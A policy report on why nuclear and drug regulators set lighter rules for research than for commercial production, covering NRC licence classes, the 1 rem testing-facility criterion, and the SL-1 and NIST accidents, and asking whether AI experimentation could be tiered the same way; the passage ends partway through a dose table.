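# Lighter rules for research than for production in nuclear power and drug development, and whether AI could be regulated the same way

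## Why research and production are regulated differently

Governments usually regulate research into a hazardous technology less strictly than its commercial use. Two nuclear reactors in the north-western United States show the difference in scale they have in mind. Reed College, a small liberal-arts college in Portland, Oregon, has a reactor that produces 250 kilowatts of heat, according to the *Reed College* page of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors. In neighbouring Washington, Energy Northwest runs a power station licensed to produce 3,544 megawatts of heat, about 14,000 times as much, according to the NRC's *Columbia Generating Station* entry. Both reactors split uranium, but Reed's is licensed for research and Energy Northwest's for commercial power.

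The Reed reactor is used for its neutrons and makes no electricity. The neutrons make some of the atoms in a sample radioactive, and the radiation these give off shows which elements the sample contains. Crease, who visited for *Physics World*, describes a student who used this method on pottery shards from the Silk Road to work out where the pots came from. Undergraduates do most of the work. About 40 of them hold operator licences at any time, according to the Reed Research Reactor's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and each has passed a three-hour written examination and a four-hour practical one, both run by the NRC. The college, which operates the reactor, says that in the worst accident, the loss of all the water around the core, air would cool the fuel and people would have to leave only the reactor room. This fits the regulator's account. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Research and Test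 Reactors* puts the emergency planning zone of such reactors well inside the owner's property, often at the walls of the reactor room.

The NRC sets a full inspection programme every year for research and test reactors of 2 megawatts or more, and every two years for smaller ones such as Reed's, according to its *Non-Power Facilities* page. Crease's claim that the NRC oversees Reed as strictly as any other reactor therefore does not hold for inspections, though it seems fair for the operators' examinations.

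### The graded approach

Nuclear regulators call this the graded approach. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes nuclear safety standards that countries widely follow, although they are not binding. Its 2022 glossary defines a graded approach as one in which the strictness of controls matches, as far as practicable, the likelihood and possible consequences of losing control.

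The IAEA's *Use of a Graded Approach in the Application of the Safety Requirements* (2023), a guide for research reactors, turns the definition into a two-step procedure. The first step is to classify the reactor by how far a radiological hazard could reach. A high-hazard reactor could affect people off the site, a medium-hazard one only people on it, and a low-hazard one nobody beyond the reactor hall and connected experimental areas. Power matters a good deal, but so do the amount and enrichment of the fuel, the planned experiments, the distance to the nearest population and how easily staff can rearrange the reactor. The second step is to decide how much effort each safety requirement deserves. For a low-hazard reactor, the operator might write a much shorter safety analysis, the regulator might inspect less often, and the reactor's safety committee might meet only a few times a year.

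But every research reactor must still have a committee. The IAEA says that all the requirements apply to every research reactor and that nobody can waive them. The operator keeps prime responsibility for safety however small the reactor is. Grading therefore changes only how much work each requirement involves. The guide contains no outright exemption like the one for scientific research in the European Union's AI Act.

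The IAEA has one set of requirements for power plants and another for research reactors, so a reactor's purpose determines which set applies. Within the research set, how strictly each requirement applies depends on the reactor's hazard. The IAEA says it treats research reactors separately because they vary so much and because their users' need for flexibility "requires a different approach to achieving and managing safety". That approach is not necessarily lighter, and it probably isn't for a large research reactor with high-pressure experiments inside it.

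### Why research gets lighter rules

The usual argument for lighter rules on research starts with size. NRC-licensed research and test reactors produce from a tenth of a watt to 20 megawatts of heat, against about 3,000 megawatts for a typical power reactor, and the NRC reasons that an accident at one would have limited consequences. This assumes that someone can determine how bad the worst accident could be before the work starts, and that nothing the experimenters do can make it worse. At Reed, physics sets the limit, because the fuel reacts less readily as it heats up, so a surge in power starts to shut the reactor down. "We can't do anything bad with it," the reactor's operations manager, Toria Ellis, told Crease.

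Regulators can be more patient when the worst possible accident is small. In November 1991, the Reed reactor released a small amount of radioactive gas, which set off alarms inside the building. Nobody could find the cause. The NRC let the reactor restart a few weeks later in the hope that running it would reveal the fault. When it did not, the agency still allowed normal operation to resume. That was a reasonable decision for a reactor whose worst accident would require evacuating one room, but it would be hard to defend for a power station.

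Still, research reactors are not always small. The largest of the NRC's research and test reactors is 200 million times as powerful as the smallest, and the IAEA has a high-hazard category for research reactors because some of them could harm people off the site.

Another argument is that research procedures change too often for a regulator to approve them in detail. A power station does much the same thing for decades, so its procedures can be approved that way. In research, equally detailed rules would either stop the work or require staff to file constant amendments. This argument assumes that staff can tell a harmless change from a dangerous one. Sometimes they can't, and the same changes that make detailed rules impractical can also make research riskier. The IAEA counts experiments and ease of reconfiguration among the factors that affect a reactor's hazard.

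One compromise is to let operators make small changes but ask them to keep a record. Reed's staff used to float rubber ducks in the reactor pool to check that the water was circulating, until a new NRC inspector had the ducks removed. Stephen Frantz, who once ran the reactor, conceded to Crease that the inspector was probably right and that he "should have filled out a 50.59", the NRC paperwork for a change to a reactor.

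Another argument for lighter rules is that research benefits the public. Research reactors make medical isotopes and help researchers measure traces of pollutants and study how radiation ages the materials in power stations. Much of the benefit goes to people other than the operator, so the operator may not earn enough to cover the cost of strict rules. Reed's reactor has almost no revenue, since the college funds it and the operators do outside work in exchange for research opportunities. The argument assumes that strict rules would stop the work, but they might only slow it or make it more expensive. Public benefit also doesn't make a reactor less hazardous, so at most it is a reason to accept more risk for the sake of what people learn.

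The last common reason is that research exposes few people. Those inside a laboratory are usually trained and know roughly what hazards they are near. According to Reed College, the most radiation any of its students has received in a year is 80 millirem. The legal limit for radiation workers is 5,000 millirem, and the natural background is about 360. But if the hazard can leave the building, through a leak or on somebody's shoes, the number of people in the room is a poor guide to the number at risk.

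### Four criteria for drawing the line

These reasons pull in different directions, and a regulator who wants a lighter tier has to choose something to sort by. Nuclear and drug regulators use four criteria, often in combination:

- The purpose criterion assigns a tier by what the work is for. US law, for example, provides one class of reactor licence for commercial use and another for research and development.
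- The hazard criterion assigns a tier by how much harm the worst credible accident could do. The NRC's 2-megawatt line for yearly inspections is a simple version, with power standing in for harm.
- The reliance criterion applies strict rules when a regulator will rely on the results to judge safety. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), a set of rules for planning, recording and auditing studies, for laboratory safety studies that support an application, while the FDA's definition of such studies leaves out "basic exploratory studies".
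- The exposure criterion applies strict rules when people outside the laboratory will be exposed to the product or activity. A company can test a compound in glassware without the FDA's leave, but it must file an investigational new drug application (IND) before it gives the compound to a volunteer.

Reliance differs from the other reasons because it has little to do with danger in the laboratory. A careless toxicity study may not hurt anyone who works on it, but it can cause harm later if officials believe the results and let people take the drug. The FDA uses these studies to judge, among other things, the risks of trials in humans and the level of use it can approve, so an error in the data can lead to mistakes in both decisions.

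The criteria mostly lead to the same result for Reed's reactor, which does research, can't do much damage, and doesn't expose the public to its radiation. In other cases they can easily lead to different results. A 20-megawatt research reactor belongs in the light tier by purpose but possibly in a heavy one by hazard. Two companies might give the same compound to the same kind of animal, one to decide whether to drop a project and the other to support an application, and the FDA would require only the second to follow GLP.

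### How a drug gets from the laboratory to the market

Drug development begins with discovery research, in which laboratories look for compounds that might treat a disease. The FDA's *Step 1* says that thousands of compounds may be candidates at this stage, but only a few look promising after early testing. Drug regulators therefore have a reason to keep research rules light, because full safety documentation for every candidate would mostly describe compounds that no patient will ever take. This reason has no close parallel in the regulation of nuclear reactors.

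Researchers test the remaining compounds in animals and in the laboratory to find out whether they could cause serious harm. The FDA's *Step 2* guide says these preclinical studies must follow good laboratory practice (GLP). The company then files an investigational new drug application (IND), which contains the animal data, information on how it makes the drug, and the plan for the trial. The FDA has 30 days to review the application and can impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops the trial.

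Human trials widen in steps. The FDA's *Step 3* guide gives these typical figures:

| Phase | People who take the drug | Usual length | Share of drugs that go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | several months | about 70% |
| 2 | up to several hundred | several months to 2 years | about 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | about 25–30% |

Multiplying these shares shows that six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3. A company with adequate results can then apply to sell the drug. Commercial manufacture follows Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP), the rules for making a drug consistently and to specification. Companies also have to make doses for volunteers in the first trial, so the FDA wants manufacturing information in the IND.

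A smaller group takes a drug before each large increase in the number of people exposed to it, and a regulator can stop human trials before the first volunteer takes a dose.

### How developers build and release an AI model

In this report, an AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A program sets the weights during a training run by feeding the model examples and repeatedly adjusting them to improve its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes the model from the system that developers build around it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or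 a computer's command line, so that it can carry out a task over many steps with little supervision.

The work runs roughly in this order:

1. Small experiments. Researchers train small models, or modify existing ones, to try out an idea before anyone pays for it at full scale.
2. The large training run. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A run that produces a model at or near the most capable yet made is a frontier training run.
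3. Further training. Developers refine the model on selected examples, or reward it for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones.
4. Testing. Developers measure what the model can do and how it behaves, and often go back to further training afterwards.
5. Internal deployment. The company's own staff use the model, whether or not anyone outside ever will.
6. Release. Customers or the public get access, either through the developer's servers or by downloading the weights, in which case the developer cannot recall them.

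The stages of AI development follow a looser order than those of drug development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes stages that overlap and repeat, and developers keep updating models after release, whereas a company that changed its molecule after Phase 3 would have a new drug. Outsiders also see little of the middle stages. According to the report, the public and policymakers know especially little about internally deployed systems.

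Some small AI experiments involve small models that can do very little. Others slightly change a finished frontier model or connect it to new tools, and the cost of such an experiment may be almost no guide to what the resulting system can do. In a technique called distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples obtained this way. A reactor's power puts some limit on the energy available to an experimenter, but it is not obvious what measurement could serve the same purpose for an AI experiment.

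If regulators were to put AI experimentation in a lighter tier than frontier training and deployment, they would need to decide what to measure when assigning each project to a tier. They could measure purpose, hazard, reliance or exposure, each of which has a record in the nuclear or the drug industry. The most important parts of that record for AI are whether officials could apply the criterion before the work began and whether the line between tiers still looked sensible after something had gone wrong.

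## How the United States licenses research reactors and power reactors

Section 104c of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers reactors useful for research and development. It directs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to impose only the "minimum amount of regulation" that will protect public health and safety, promote the common defence and security, and permit "widespread and diverse research and development". Section 103 covers reactors for industrial or commercial purposes and contains no such instruction. The NRC names each licence after the section that authorises it, so a university reactor has a class 104c licence and a new power station gets a class 103 licence.

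The NRC must keep the public safe whether it licenses a reactor under section 103 or section 104c. Section 104c limits it to the minimum regulation it finds necessary to do so, which mainly affects how strongly it must justify a new requirement. The NRC's *Non-Power Reactor (NPR) License Renewal Rulemaking* (2012), a study of possible reforms, describes the minimum clause as the "fundamental constraint" on any change to the rules for these reactors. It says that even requiring universities to keep safety reports up to date would need scrutiny under the clause, because it would add to their work.

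The NRC's *Cost Expenditure Criteria for Research and Development Utilization Facilities* (2026) lists the extra requirements that come with a commercial licence. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts that Congress created in the Act, reviews the application. The NRC must hold a hearing before it grants a construction permit, even if nobody objects to the reactor. The licence lasts at most 40 years, although its holder can apply to renew it.

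Congress sorted reactors by potential harm as well as purpose. The NRC uses the term "testing facilities" for non-power reactors that could do more harm in an accident than an ordinary research reactor. A testing facility can hold a class 104c licence, but the Act still requires a hearing on its construction permit, according to the NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026). It also needs a review by the advisory committee and a full environmental impact statement, and it must meet stricter rules on where it can be built. The only testing facility now operating belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement laboratory whose reactor had an accident in 2021. The company Kairos has a permit to build another, called Hermes.

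### What each kind of reactor must do

The last column of this table describes a typical large power station.

| | Research reactor | Testing facility | Power reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat output | Up to 10 megawatts among those now operating | 20 megawatts at NIST | About 3,000 megawatts |
| Licence term | None, for most | Up to 40 years, renewable | Up to 40 years, renewable for 20 at a time |
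| Safety analysis | Accident dose to the public of 1 rem or less; report updated at least every 5 years | Accident dose compared with 25 rem; report updated at least every 5 years | Accident dose compared with 25 rem; report updated at least every 2 years |
| Emergency planning | Zone often ends at the walls of the reactor room, but extends beyond the facility from 2 megawatts | Zone extends beyond the facility | Zones of about 10 miles for the radioactive plume and 50 miles for food and water |
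| Operators | Licensed by the NRC | Licensed by the NRC | Licensed by the NRC, with training on a simulator |
| Security | Depends on the nuclear material held; protection against sabotage from 2 megawatts | Includes protection against sabotage | Armed guards who train to repel an attack |
| Inspection | Every year from 2 megawatts, every two years below that | Every year | Inspectors stationed at the plant |

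A rem is a unit of radiation dose. Reed College puts natural background radiation at 360 millirem a year, so one rem is nearly three years' worth.

The most lightly regulated reactors still have a version of nearly every duty, which is how the IAEA says grading should work. A college that wants to run a small reactor needs a construction permit, an operating licence and an analysis of the worst accident. It also needs emergency and security plans, operators who have passed the NRC's examinations, and technical specifications, which are binding limits on how staff run the reactor. It reports its maintenance work to the NRC every year. Section 50.59 of the regulations lets it make a minor change without asking permission, but it must first evaluate the change and keep a record. Reed's staff overlooked this section when they floated their rubber ducks.

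In its final rule on licence renewal, the NRC (2024) wrote that a non-power facility's staff ranges from one part-time employee to four or five full-time ones, who usually handle licensing on top of their other jobs. Requiring the same paperwork as for a power station would probably force many of these reactors to close, whether or not it made them safer.

Power stations do have one protection that research licensees lack. Under the NRC's backfit rule, the agency generally cannot make a licensed plant change its design or procedures unless it shows that the change would substantially increase safety and justify its cost. There are exceptions, such as when the plant would otherwise not be adequately safe. The rule does not apply to non-power facilities, according to *Non-power Production or Utilization Facility (NPUF) License Renewal Rulemaking* by Holly Cruz, who heads the NRC branch that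 licenses them. In 2024, however, the NRC promised to clarify later whether its backfitting policy covers commercial non-power facilities.

A university therefore has fewer rules to follow than a power company but less protection against new ones. Its main legal defence is the minimum clause in section 104c, which is vaguer than the backfit rule and does not require the NRC to compare costs with benefits. The weaker protection arguably makes a light tier tolerable for a regulator, which can start with few requirements and add more if it learns that the hazard is worse than it thought.

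### Why most research licences no longer expire

Until 2025, research licences had expiry dates, and the review for renewing one was in some ways broader than the review for renewing a power station's licence. Congress had set no time limit for class 104c licences, but the NRC imposed its own maximum of 40 years. Renewal was mostly an administrative step until the mid-1970s, when the agency decided that renewing a licence was much like issuing a new one and began to examine the whole reactor again. When it renews a power station's licence, it looks mainly at how well the operator manages ageing equipment.

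Power companies had to update their safety reports regularly, while universities had to submit one only when renewing a reactor's licence, often 20 years after the last. This lighter rule saved universities a modest regular task but made renewal much more work, because staff left in the meantime and the documents became outdated. The NRC found in its 2012 study that licensees could not always produce the calculations behind their own reactor's design. Its reviewers had to work out what had changed since the last licence before they could decide whether to grant another.

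The NRC also repeatedly postponed renewals. It suspended them for several years after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, and deferred many again after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when security work took priority. A reactor could keep running on its old licence as long as its operator had applied for renewal at least 30 days before it expired, and several ran this way for years. The NRC was evidently willing to let small reactors go without renewal reviews for a long time, though that does not show that the reviews were useless.

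In 2008 the commissioners who run the NRC told staff to simplify the process. As a stopgap, staff began in 2009 to give reactors below 2 megawatts a narrower review, which concentrated on the design and operation of the reactor, the accident analysis and the technical specifications. By 2012 this covered 26 reactors, while five larger ones still had the full review. The permanent solution took until December 2024. It works like this:

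1. A new class 104c licence has no end date, unless it is for a testing facility.
2. For existing research reactors, the NRC removes the end date by order if the reactor has already passed a renewal review under the agency's 1996 guidance. The few that have not must go through one last renewal.
3. Each licensee sends the NRC a complete, current safety report by a deadline between one and five years after the rule took effect on 29 January 2025. After that it sends an update at least every five years.
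4. Testing facilities and commercial non-power reactors keep fixed terms. To go on operating during a renewal review, they must now apply two years before the licence expires.

The NRC argued that research reactors pose little risk, age with few problems and change slowly in design. Of the 30 facilities it counted as eligible, 26 have cores under water in a tank or pool. Of those, 24 need no emergency cooling system, because the fuel does not produce enough leftover heat to damage itself. The other two need emergency cooling only for a limited time after shutdown.

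There is also fairly strong evidence that research reactors change little. All the non-power licensees together ask the NRC for about five licence amendments a year, and each facility evaluates about five smaller changes a year under section 50.59. This somewhat weakens the argument that research needs light rules because its procedures change often, since the samples at a university reactor may change every week while the reactor stays much the same for decades.

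The case on ageing is harder to judge. The NRC says that renewal reviews found no significant ageing problems. But in 2012 its staff listed eleven ageing-related topics on which applications had included too little information, including leaks from pools, buried pipes and fuel cladding more than 40 years old. Both accounts can be true, because a gap in an application doesn't show that the equipment has a problem. Still, the renewal process led reviewers to ask about these topics, and they will now have to rely on inspections, annual reports and the five-yearly updates to prompt the same questions.

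The public also loses the regular chance that renewal gave outsiders to question whether a reactor was safe. They can still read the updates and petition the NRC to act, and the agency can suspend or revoke a licence at any time. But petitioners have to persuade the NRC to open a case, which used to happen automatically when a licence was expiring.

The savings are small. The NRC expects to save $12 million over 20 years and expects licensees to save a combined $5.5 million. The average facility would save about $4,000 to $8,000 a year, which probably still helps if it has only one part-time employee to handle licensing.

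### From 10 megawatts to 1 rem

The same rule changed how the NRC tells a testing facility from a research reactor. Under the old definition, a non-power reactor was a testing facility if its licence allowed more than 10 megawatts of heat. The limit fell to 1 megawatt if the reactor had any of these features:

- a loop of circulating fluid through the core for experiments on fuel
- liquid fuel
- a space for experiments in the core with a cross-section of more than 16 square inches, which is an opening about four inches on each side

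Power alone evidently never seemed a good enough measure of danger. Some experiments make a small reactor more dangerous, and the definition uses physical features as a rough guide to which ones.

Under the new definition, a non-power reactor is a testing facility if an accident could give a member of the public more than 1 rem. The applicant works out the most serious accidents it can reasonably postulate, including those caused by experiments, assuming that the reactor runs at its highest planned power. It then estimates the dose to anyone outside the controlled area for as long as the accident lasts, counting both direct radiation from the building and radioactive material that escapes. If the estimate is 1 rem or less, the reactor stays out of this stricter class unless the NRC's commissioners decide that its design, operation or use is risky enough to include it.

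The figure comes from US Environmental Protection Agency guidance, which recommends that people shelter or evacuate when they would otherwise receive between 1 and 5 rem early in a radiological emergency. Below 1 rem, it recommends no protective action. The line therefore means that an accident at a research reactor should not require the neighbours to take protective action.

This relaxed the standard for ordinary research reactors. The NRC had previously judged their accident analyses against the dose that a member of the public may receive in a normal year, which was 0.5 rem until 1994 and 0.1 rem after that. In a 1972 case about Columbia University's reactor, the agency's appeal board had found the 0.5 rem limit too strict for accidents, yet the NRC later applied the even lower one. Testing facilities had a criterion of 25 rem to the whole body, which the NRC thought too high for smaller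 reactors. The new figure of 1 rem is between the two. It does not permit anyone to expose the public to that dose, and the limit of 0.1 rem a year for normal operation still applies.

There were good reasons to drop the 10-megawatt line. In 2012 the NRC could find no documented technical basis for the figure, although several sets of requirements depended on it, and in 2024 it admitted that the basis for the 1-megawatt line was not properly documented either. Power is also only a partial measure of hazard. A more powerful reactor builds up more radioactive material in its fuel, but the harm depends on how much of that material escapes, which depends on the fuel, the water, the building and any other barriers. Reactors of equal power can differ greatly in how much they would release, but under a power limit the operator of a safer one must meet the same requirements as the others.

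NIST made this argument to the NRC in its comments on an earlier draft, calling the 10-megawatt threshold "arbitrary", and the NRC revised its definitions in response. NIST had a stake in the outcome, since it runs the only operating reactor above the threshold, but its argument still seems right. The argument may not have helped NIST much, because Cruz still lists its reactor among those whose licences expire.

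A power limit is easier to check than a limit on accident dose. A reactor's maximum power is stated on its licence, and the applicant can't change it by modelling accidents differently. The calculated dose depends on which accidents the applicant considers and what it assumes about them. The NRC reviews the analysis, but if it and the applicant overlook the same accident, the reactor can end up in the wrong class. The commissioners' authority to reclassify a reactor helps only if someone notices the omission.

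Perhaps for this reason, the NRC still uses a threshold of 2 megawatts to decide how often to inspect a reactor and whether its operator must protect it against sabotage. In 2009, staff defended that threshold as a long-standing marker of risk that agreed with their security assessments. The 10-megawatt limit also remains in an exemption from annual fees for government-owned research reactors, because Congress wrote that definition and the NRC could not change it. NIST's reactor would still be too big for the exemption even if a new analysis put it under 1 rem.

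An accident dose can be estimated before a reactor is built, and the NRC requires the estimate with the application for a construction permit. A good estimate requires understanding what can go wrong. When the NRC adopted the dose criterion, it had about 60 years of experience with small reactors, most of them simple and many of them similar. The case for the criterion would have been much weaker in the 1950s, when a crude power limit may have been the best anyone could do.

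### How much a research reactor can sell

Whether a reactor falls under class 104c or class 103 depends on its purpose, which is hard to measure when one reactor has several uses. A university might use its reactor both to teach students and to make medical isotopes for a hospital. The NRC decides such cases by looking at how the licensee spends its money.

Under the old rule, a reactor needed a commercial licence if more than half of the annual cost of owning and operating it went towards producing materials, products or energy for sale, or towards selling services. Under the new rule, which took effect on 24 April 2026, a reactor needs a commercial licence if more than 75% of that cost goes towards selling energy and "nonenergy services" combined, or if more than 50% goes towards selling energy alone. Selling research, education or training does not count under either rule.

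Take a reactor that costs $10 million a year to own and run:

| Commercial activity | Share of costs | Licence under the old rule | Licence under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million devoted to isotope sales | 70%, none of it for energy | Commercial | Research |
| $5.5 million devoted to selling energy | 55%, all of it for energy | Commercial | Commercial |

The isotope producer was well over the old limit of 50%, but it is under the new limit of 75% and sells no energy. The energy seller is also below 75%, but it exceeds the separate limit on energy sales. The most commercial reactor that could still qualify for a research licence would devote half of its costs to selling energy and a quarter to selling other services.

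The first example involves selling isotopes, which are physical goods, and the NRC does not explain whether that counts as a service. The old rule mentioned materials and products, but the new limits mention only energy and nonenergy services. At $7 million, the reactor is below 75% whether or not isotope sales count, but the answer would matter for a reactor that devoted $9 million to them.

Congress first wrote these limits in a 2019 law, which capped the share of a reactor's annual costs that the licensee could recover through sales. In 2024 it changed the cap to the share of those costs that the licensee could devote to sales. The two shares can differ widely for a subsidised service. Suppose the isotope producer has annual costs of $10 million and spends $7 million of that on its isotopes, but customers pay only $4 million for them. It recovers 40% of its costs through sales but devotes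 70% to them. The 2024 limit is harder for this producer to meet, though it probably better describes what the reactor is for.

NRC staff complained in 2012 that the old rule did not explain how to classify a reactor that was commercial one year and not the next. The new rule also refers to annual costs and provides no averaging period, so the same problem arises for a reactor that spends 74% of its costs on sales one year and 77% the next.

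The NRC estimated that the change would save only about $44,000 in total. That estimate rests mostly on the assumption that each of its 32 existing class 104c licensees would otherwise have asked for an exemption. The NRC did not expect the rule to attract any new applicants, and it skipped the usual public comment period because Congress had already fixed the percentages.

The cost test is a poor way to sort reactors by danger. The isotope producer has the same fuel, pool and neighbours whether it spends 49% or 51% of its budget on sales. Under the old rule, spending more than half would have meant a commercial licence, with its advisory committee, mandatory hearing and fixed term. One could defend the test by arguing that paying customers may want the reactor to run longer hours and give the operator a reason to put off a shutdown. But that argument is about how the reactor operates, and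 a regulator could check operating hours directly.

The 1 rem criterion partly makes up for this. Since 2025 the NRC has applied it to commercial non-power reactors as well, so any non-power reactor that could give the public a larger dose is a testing facility, commercial or not. But a commercial reactor whose worst accident would be trivial still has to meet the extra requirements of section 103.

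### The wider rewrite of the NRC's rules

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. Neither the cost rule, which was already under way, nor the 2024 renewal rule is part of that effort. As of early December 2026, most of the rewrite concerns power stations, but parts of it affect other reactors or narrow the gap between the rules for the two.

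One part has been in force since 15 May 2026 and gives the NRC more freedom in how it runs mandatory hearings. The presiding officer no longer has to make a fixed list of environmental findings, a requirement the NRC's predecessor introduced after losing a court case in 1971. The agency can also hold the hearing earlier so that it does not delay the permit. The change affects testing facilities, whose construction permits still require a mandatory hearing, but not ordinary research reactors, which never needed one.

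Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), which reproduces an NRC announcement of 12 November, describes a rule that would focus the advisory committee's reviews on important safety questions, including those raised by "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. The rule takes effect 75 days after publication, in about late January 2027 at the earliest, unless the NRC receives significant objections. It is not clear how much the rule would change for testing facilities, many of which are likely to be novel.

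The largest proposal came out on 1 July 2026 and runs to more than 550 pages. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026), it would let the NRC renew operating licences for 40 years at a time instead of 20. The public comment period closed on 31 August. The NRC (2026) presented the package as a reform for nuclear power plants, but it includes changes to section 50.59, which research reactors also use. A licensee could use numerical risk estimates to show that a change does not need approval, and could switch to new methods of analysis without the NRC review now required first. If those provisions end up covering every licensee, a university could benefit, although a college with a part-time licensing officer may have no one to calculate the risks.

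Another proposal would remove the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) from the radiation protection rules. The phrase means that licensees should keep doses well below the legal limits where they reasonably can. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the agency wanted to stop pushing licensees towards an "open ended" expectation, according to ANS's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*. The NRC's radiation protection standards also apply to research reactors, so universities may notice this change more than any other part of the rewrite.

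If the NRC adopts these proposals, all the extra requirements of a commercial licence will have become lighter: the hearing, the committee's review and the fixed term, through longer renewals. Research licensees will keep their advantage, but it will be smaller. The agency has also made it easier for commercial applicants to build on safety reviews by the Department of Energy, which authorises some demonstration reactors itself.

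The most direct challenge to sorting reactors by purpose is a proposed NRC rule for very small power reactors. *NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing* (Acharya, 2026) reported that the NRC released it on 24 April 2026, the day the cost rule took effect. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, the NRC considered using its existing licensing frameworks but chose to write a separate one for lower-risk reactors that meet certain entry criteria. The expected customers include military bases, remote communities and factories that need heat. Under the proposal, a company could get faster and simpler licensing for a reactor built only to sell energy, on the ground that the reactor poses little risk, even if the company did no research.

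## The accidents at SL-1 in 1961 and the NIST research reactor in 2021

The case for regulating small reactors lightly depends on their accidents being small too. Two accidents in the United States help test this. In 1961, an explosion at SL-1, an Army prototype in Idaho, killed three operators. In 2021, part of the fuel in NIST's reactor in Maryland melted, but nobody was hurt. Both accidents began with routine work before a restart rather than an experiment.

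### SL-1

SL-1 was rated at 3 megawatts of heat, slightly above the NRC's present threshold for yearly inspections. It was the first of several prototypes for small Army power plants at remote sites, according to Idaho National Laboratory, and it started up in August 1958. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, hired Combustion Engineering to operate it, according to *Some Aspects of the WTR and SL-1 Accidents*. Soldiers worked the shifts. The reactor had no civilian licence, so the AEC was overseeing the safety of its own project.

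On the night of 3 January 1961, three men were preparing to restart the SL-1 reactor after an 11-day holiday shutdown. They had to reconnect the control rods to their drive motors. The rods absorb neutrons and so hold back the chain reaction. The procedure called for lifting a rod four inches by hand, according to Hackaday's *The Deadliest US Nuclear Accident Is Not What You Think* (2025). One of the men lifted the central rod about 20 inches. Workers who later took the reactor apart found the rod jammed at a position matching this distance, according to the *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation, May 1961 thru July 1962*.

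A reactor is critical when its chain reaction just sustains itself. In normal operation, a small share of the neutrons appear seconds after the atoms split, which slows changes in power enough for people and machines to control them. A prompt-critical reactor sustains its chain reaction without these late neutrons, so its power can multiply within thousandths of a second. SL-1 would have become critical with the central rod 16 or 17 inches out, according to Atomic Insights' *What Caused the SL-1 Accident?*, and it became prompt critical at 20 inches.

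Nelson (1961), in *Report on the SL-1 Incident*, estimated that the accident released about 50 megawatt-seconds of energy, and later estimates were higher. At its rated power, SL-1 would have taken about 17 seconds to produce that much heat. In the accident, it did so in a fraction of a second. The heat turned water into steam, which drove the water above the core into the lid of the vessel. *The SL-1 disaster*, by What is Nuclear, puts the pressure at 10,000 pounds per square inch.

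The main design flaw was that moving a single rod could start the chain reaction. The motors moved too slowly to cause such a surge, but nothing stopped a person from lifting the rod fast enough by hand. AEC commissioner Robert Wilson said afterwards that future designs would not let a reactor go critical when one rod moved, according to Idaho National Laboratory. Nobody knows why the man lifted the rod so far. It had a history of sticking, so it may have suddenly come free as he pulled hard.

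SL-1's research purpose was also a reason for supervising it less. Combustion Engineering provided supervisors for unusual work, but the night shift's job counted as routine. According to the investigation board's report, AEC and Army officials believed that putting supervisors on routine night shifts would defeat part of the project's purpose, which was to learn how the plant ran with only military staff. The board also found that the AEC had not clearly decided who was responsible for continuing safety inspections, and thought a clearer assignment might conceivably have prevented the accident.

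The SL-1 accident shows that a reactor's rated power is a poor guide to how severe its worst accident could be. SL-1 was rated at 3 megawatts, well below the 10-megawatt threshold that the NRC used for testing facilities until 2025. A power limit restricts how hard operators may run a reactor, but SL-1 was supposed to be shut down when it exploded. The accident cannot show whether the rules for licensed research reactors are too light, because those rules did not apply to SL-1.

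The 1 rem criterion that replaced this line has a different gap, since it counts only the dose to the public. SL-1 released about 80 curies of radioactive iodine, which did not seem significant because the site was in a remote desert, according to the catalogue entry for the Atomic Energy Commission's *SL-1 Accident Briefing Report*. A reactor could therefore meet the criterion even if an accident could kill everyone in the building. Design rules such as Wilson's, along with the licensing of operators, have to protect the staff.

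### How the fuel melted at NIST

NIST's 20-megawatt reactor is in Gaithersburg, a suburb of Washington. About 3,000 researchers used its neutrons each year before the accident. At the time, it was the only operating reactor classed as a testing facility, so it had to meet stricter rules than any university reactor.

Staff refuel the reactor about eight times a year, moving its 30 fuel elements from above with long tools. In 2021 they could not see whether an element had latched into place. The licence therefore required them to check every element they had handled, by measuring its height with the main pumps running, turning its head in the latching direction, or inspecting it visually. The NRC's *Special Inspection Report No. 05000184/2022201* (2022) found that on 4 January 2021 they completed none of these checks properly.

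The inspectors concluded from video footage that one element had latched correctly, but that operators probably knocked it loose while measuring its height. A later shift should have caught the problem. Of the two operators who did the final check, one had no training in it and the other had done it only once before, more than two years earlier. They worked from memory, turned the tool the wrong way and bypassed a clutch that would have prevented this. Their crew chief was in the control room and did not watch.

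Over the next month, staff started and stopped the coolant pumps more than 40 times, which may have helped shift the loose element. By the restart on 3 February, the element was sitting at an angle, three or four inches too high, and little cooling water could get through. Operators held the reactor at 10 megawatts and then began to raise the power. At about 17 megawatts the power suddenly dropped. Ninety seconds later, radiation in the exhaust stack triggered an automatic shutdown. The licence required the fuel's aluminium cladding to stay below 450°C, but some of it had melted, which takes at least 580°C.

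The NRC's *Interim Special Inspection Report No. 05000184/2021201* (2021) compared the doses with the legal limits and with an estimate from 2009 of the worst accident at the reactor:

| | Dose in the accident | Worst-case estimate | Legal limit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed worker | 1,169 millirem | 4,000 millirem | 5,000 millirem |
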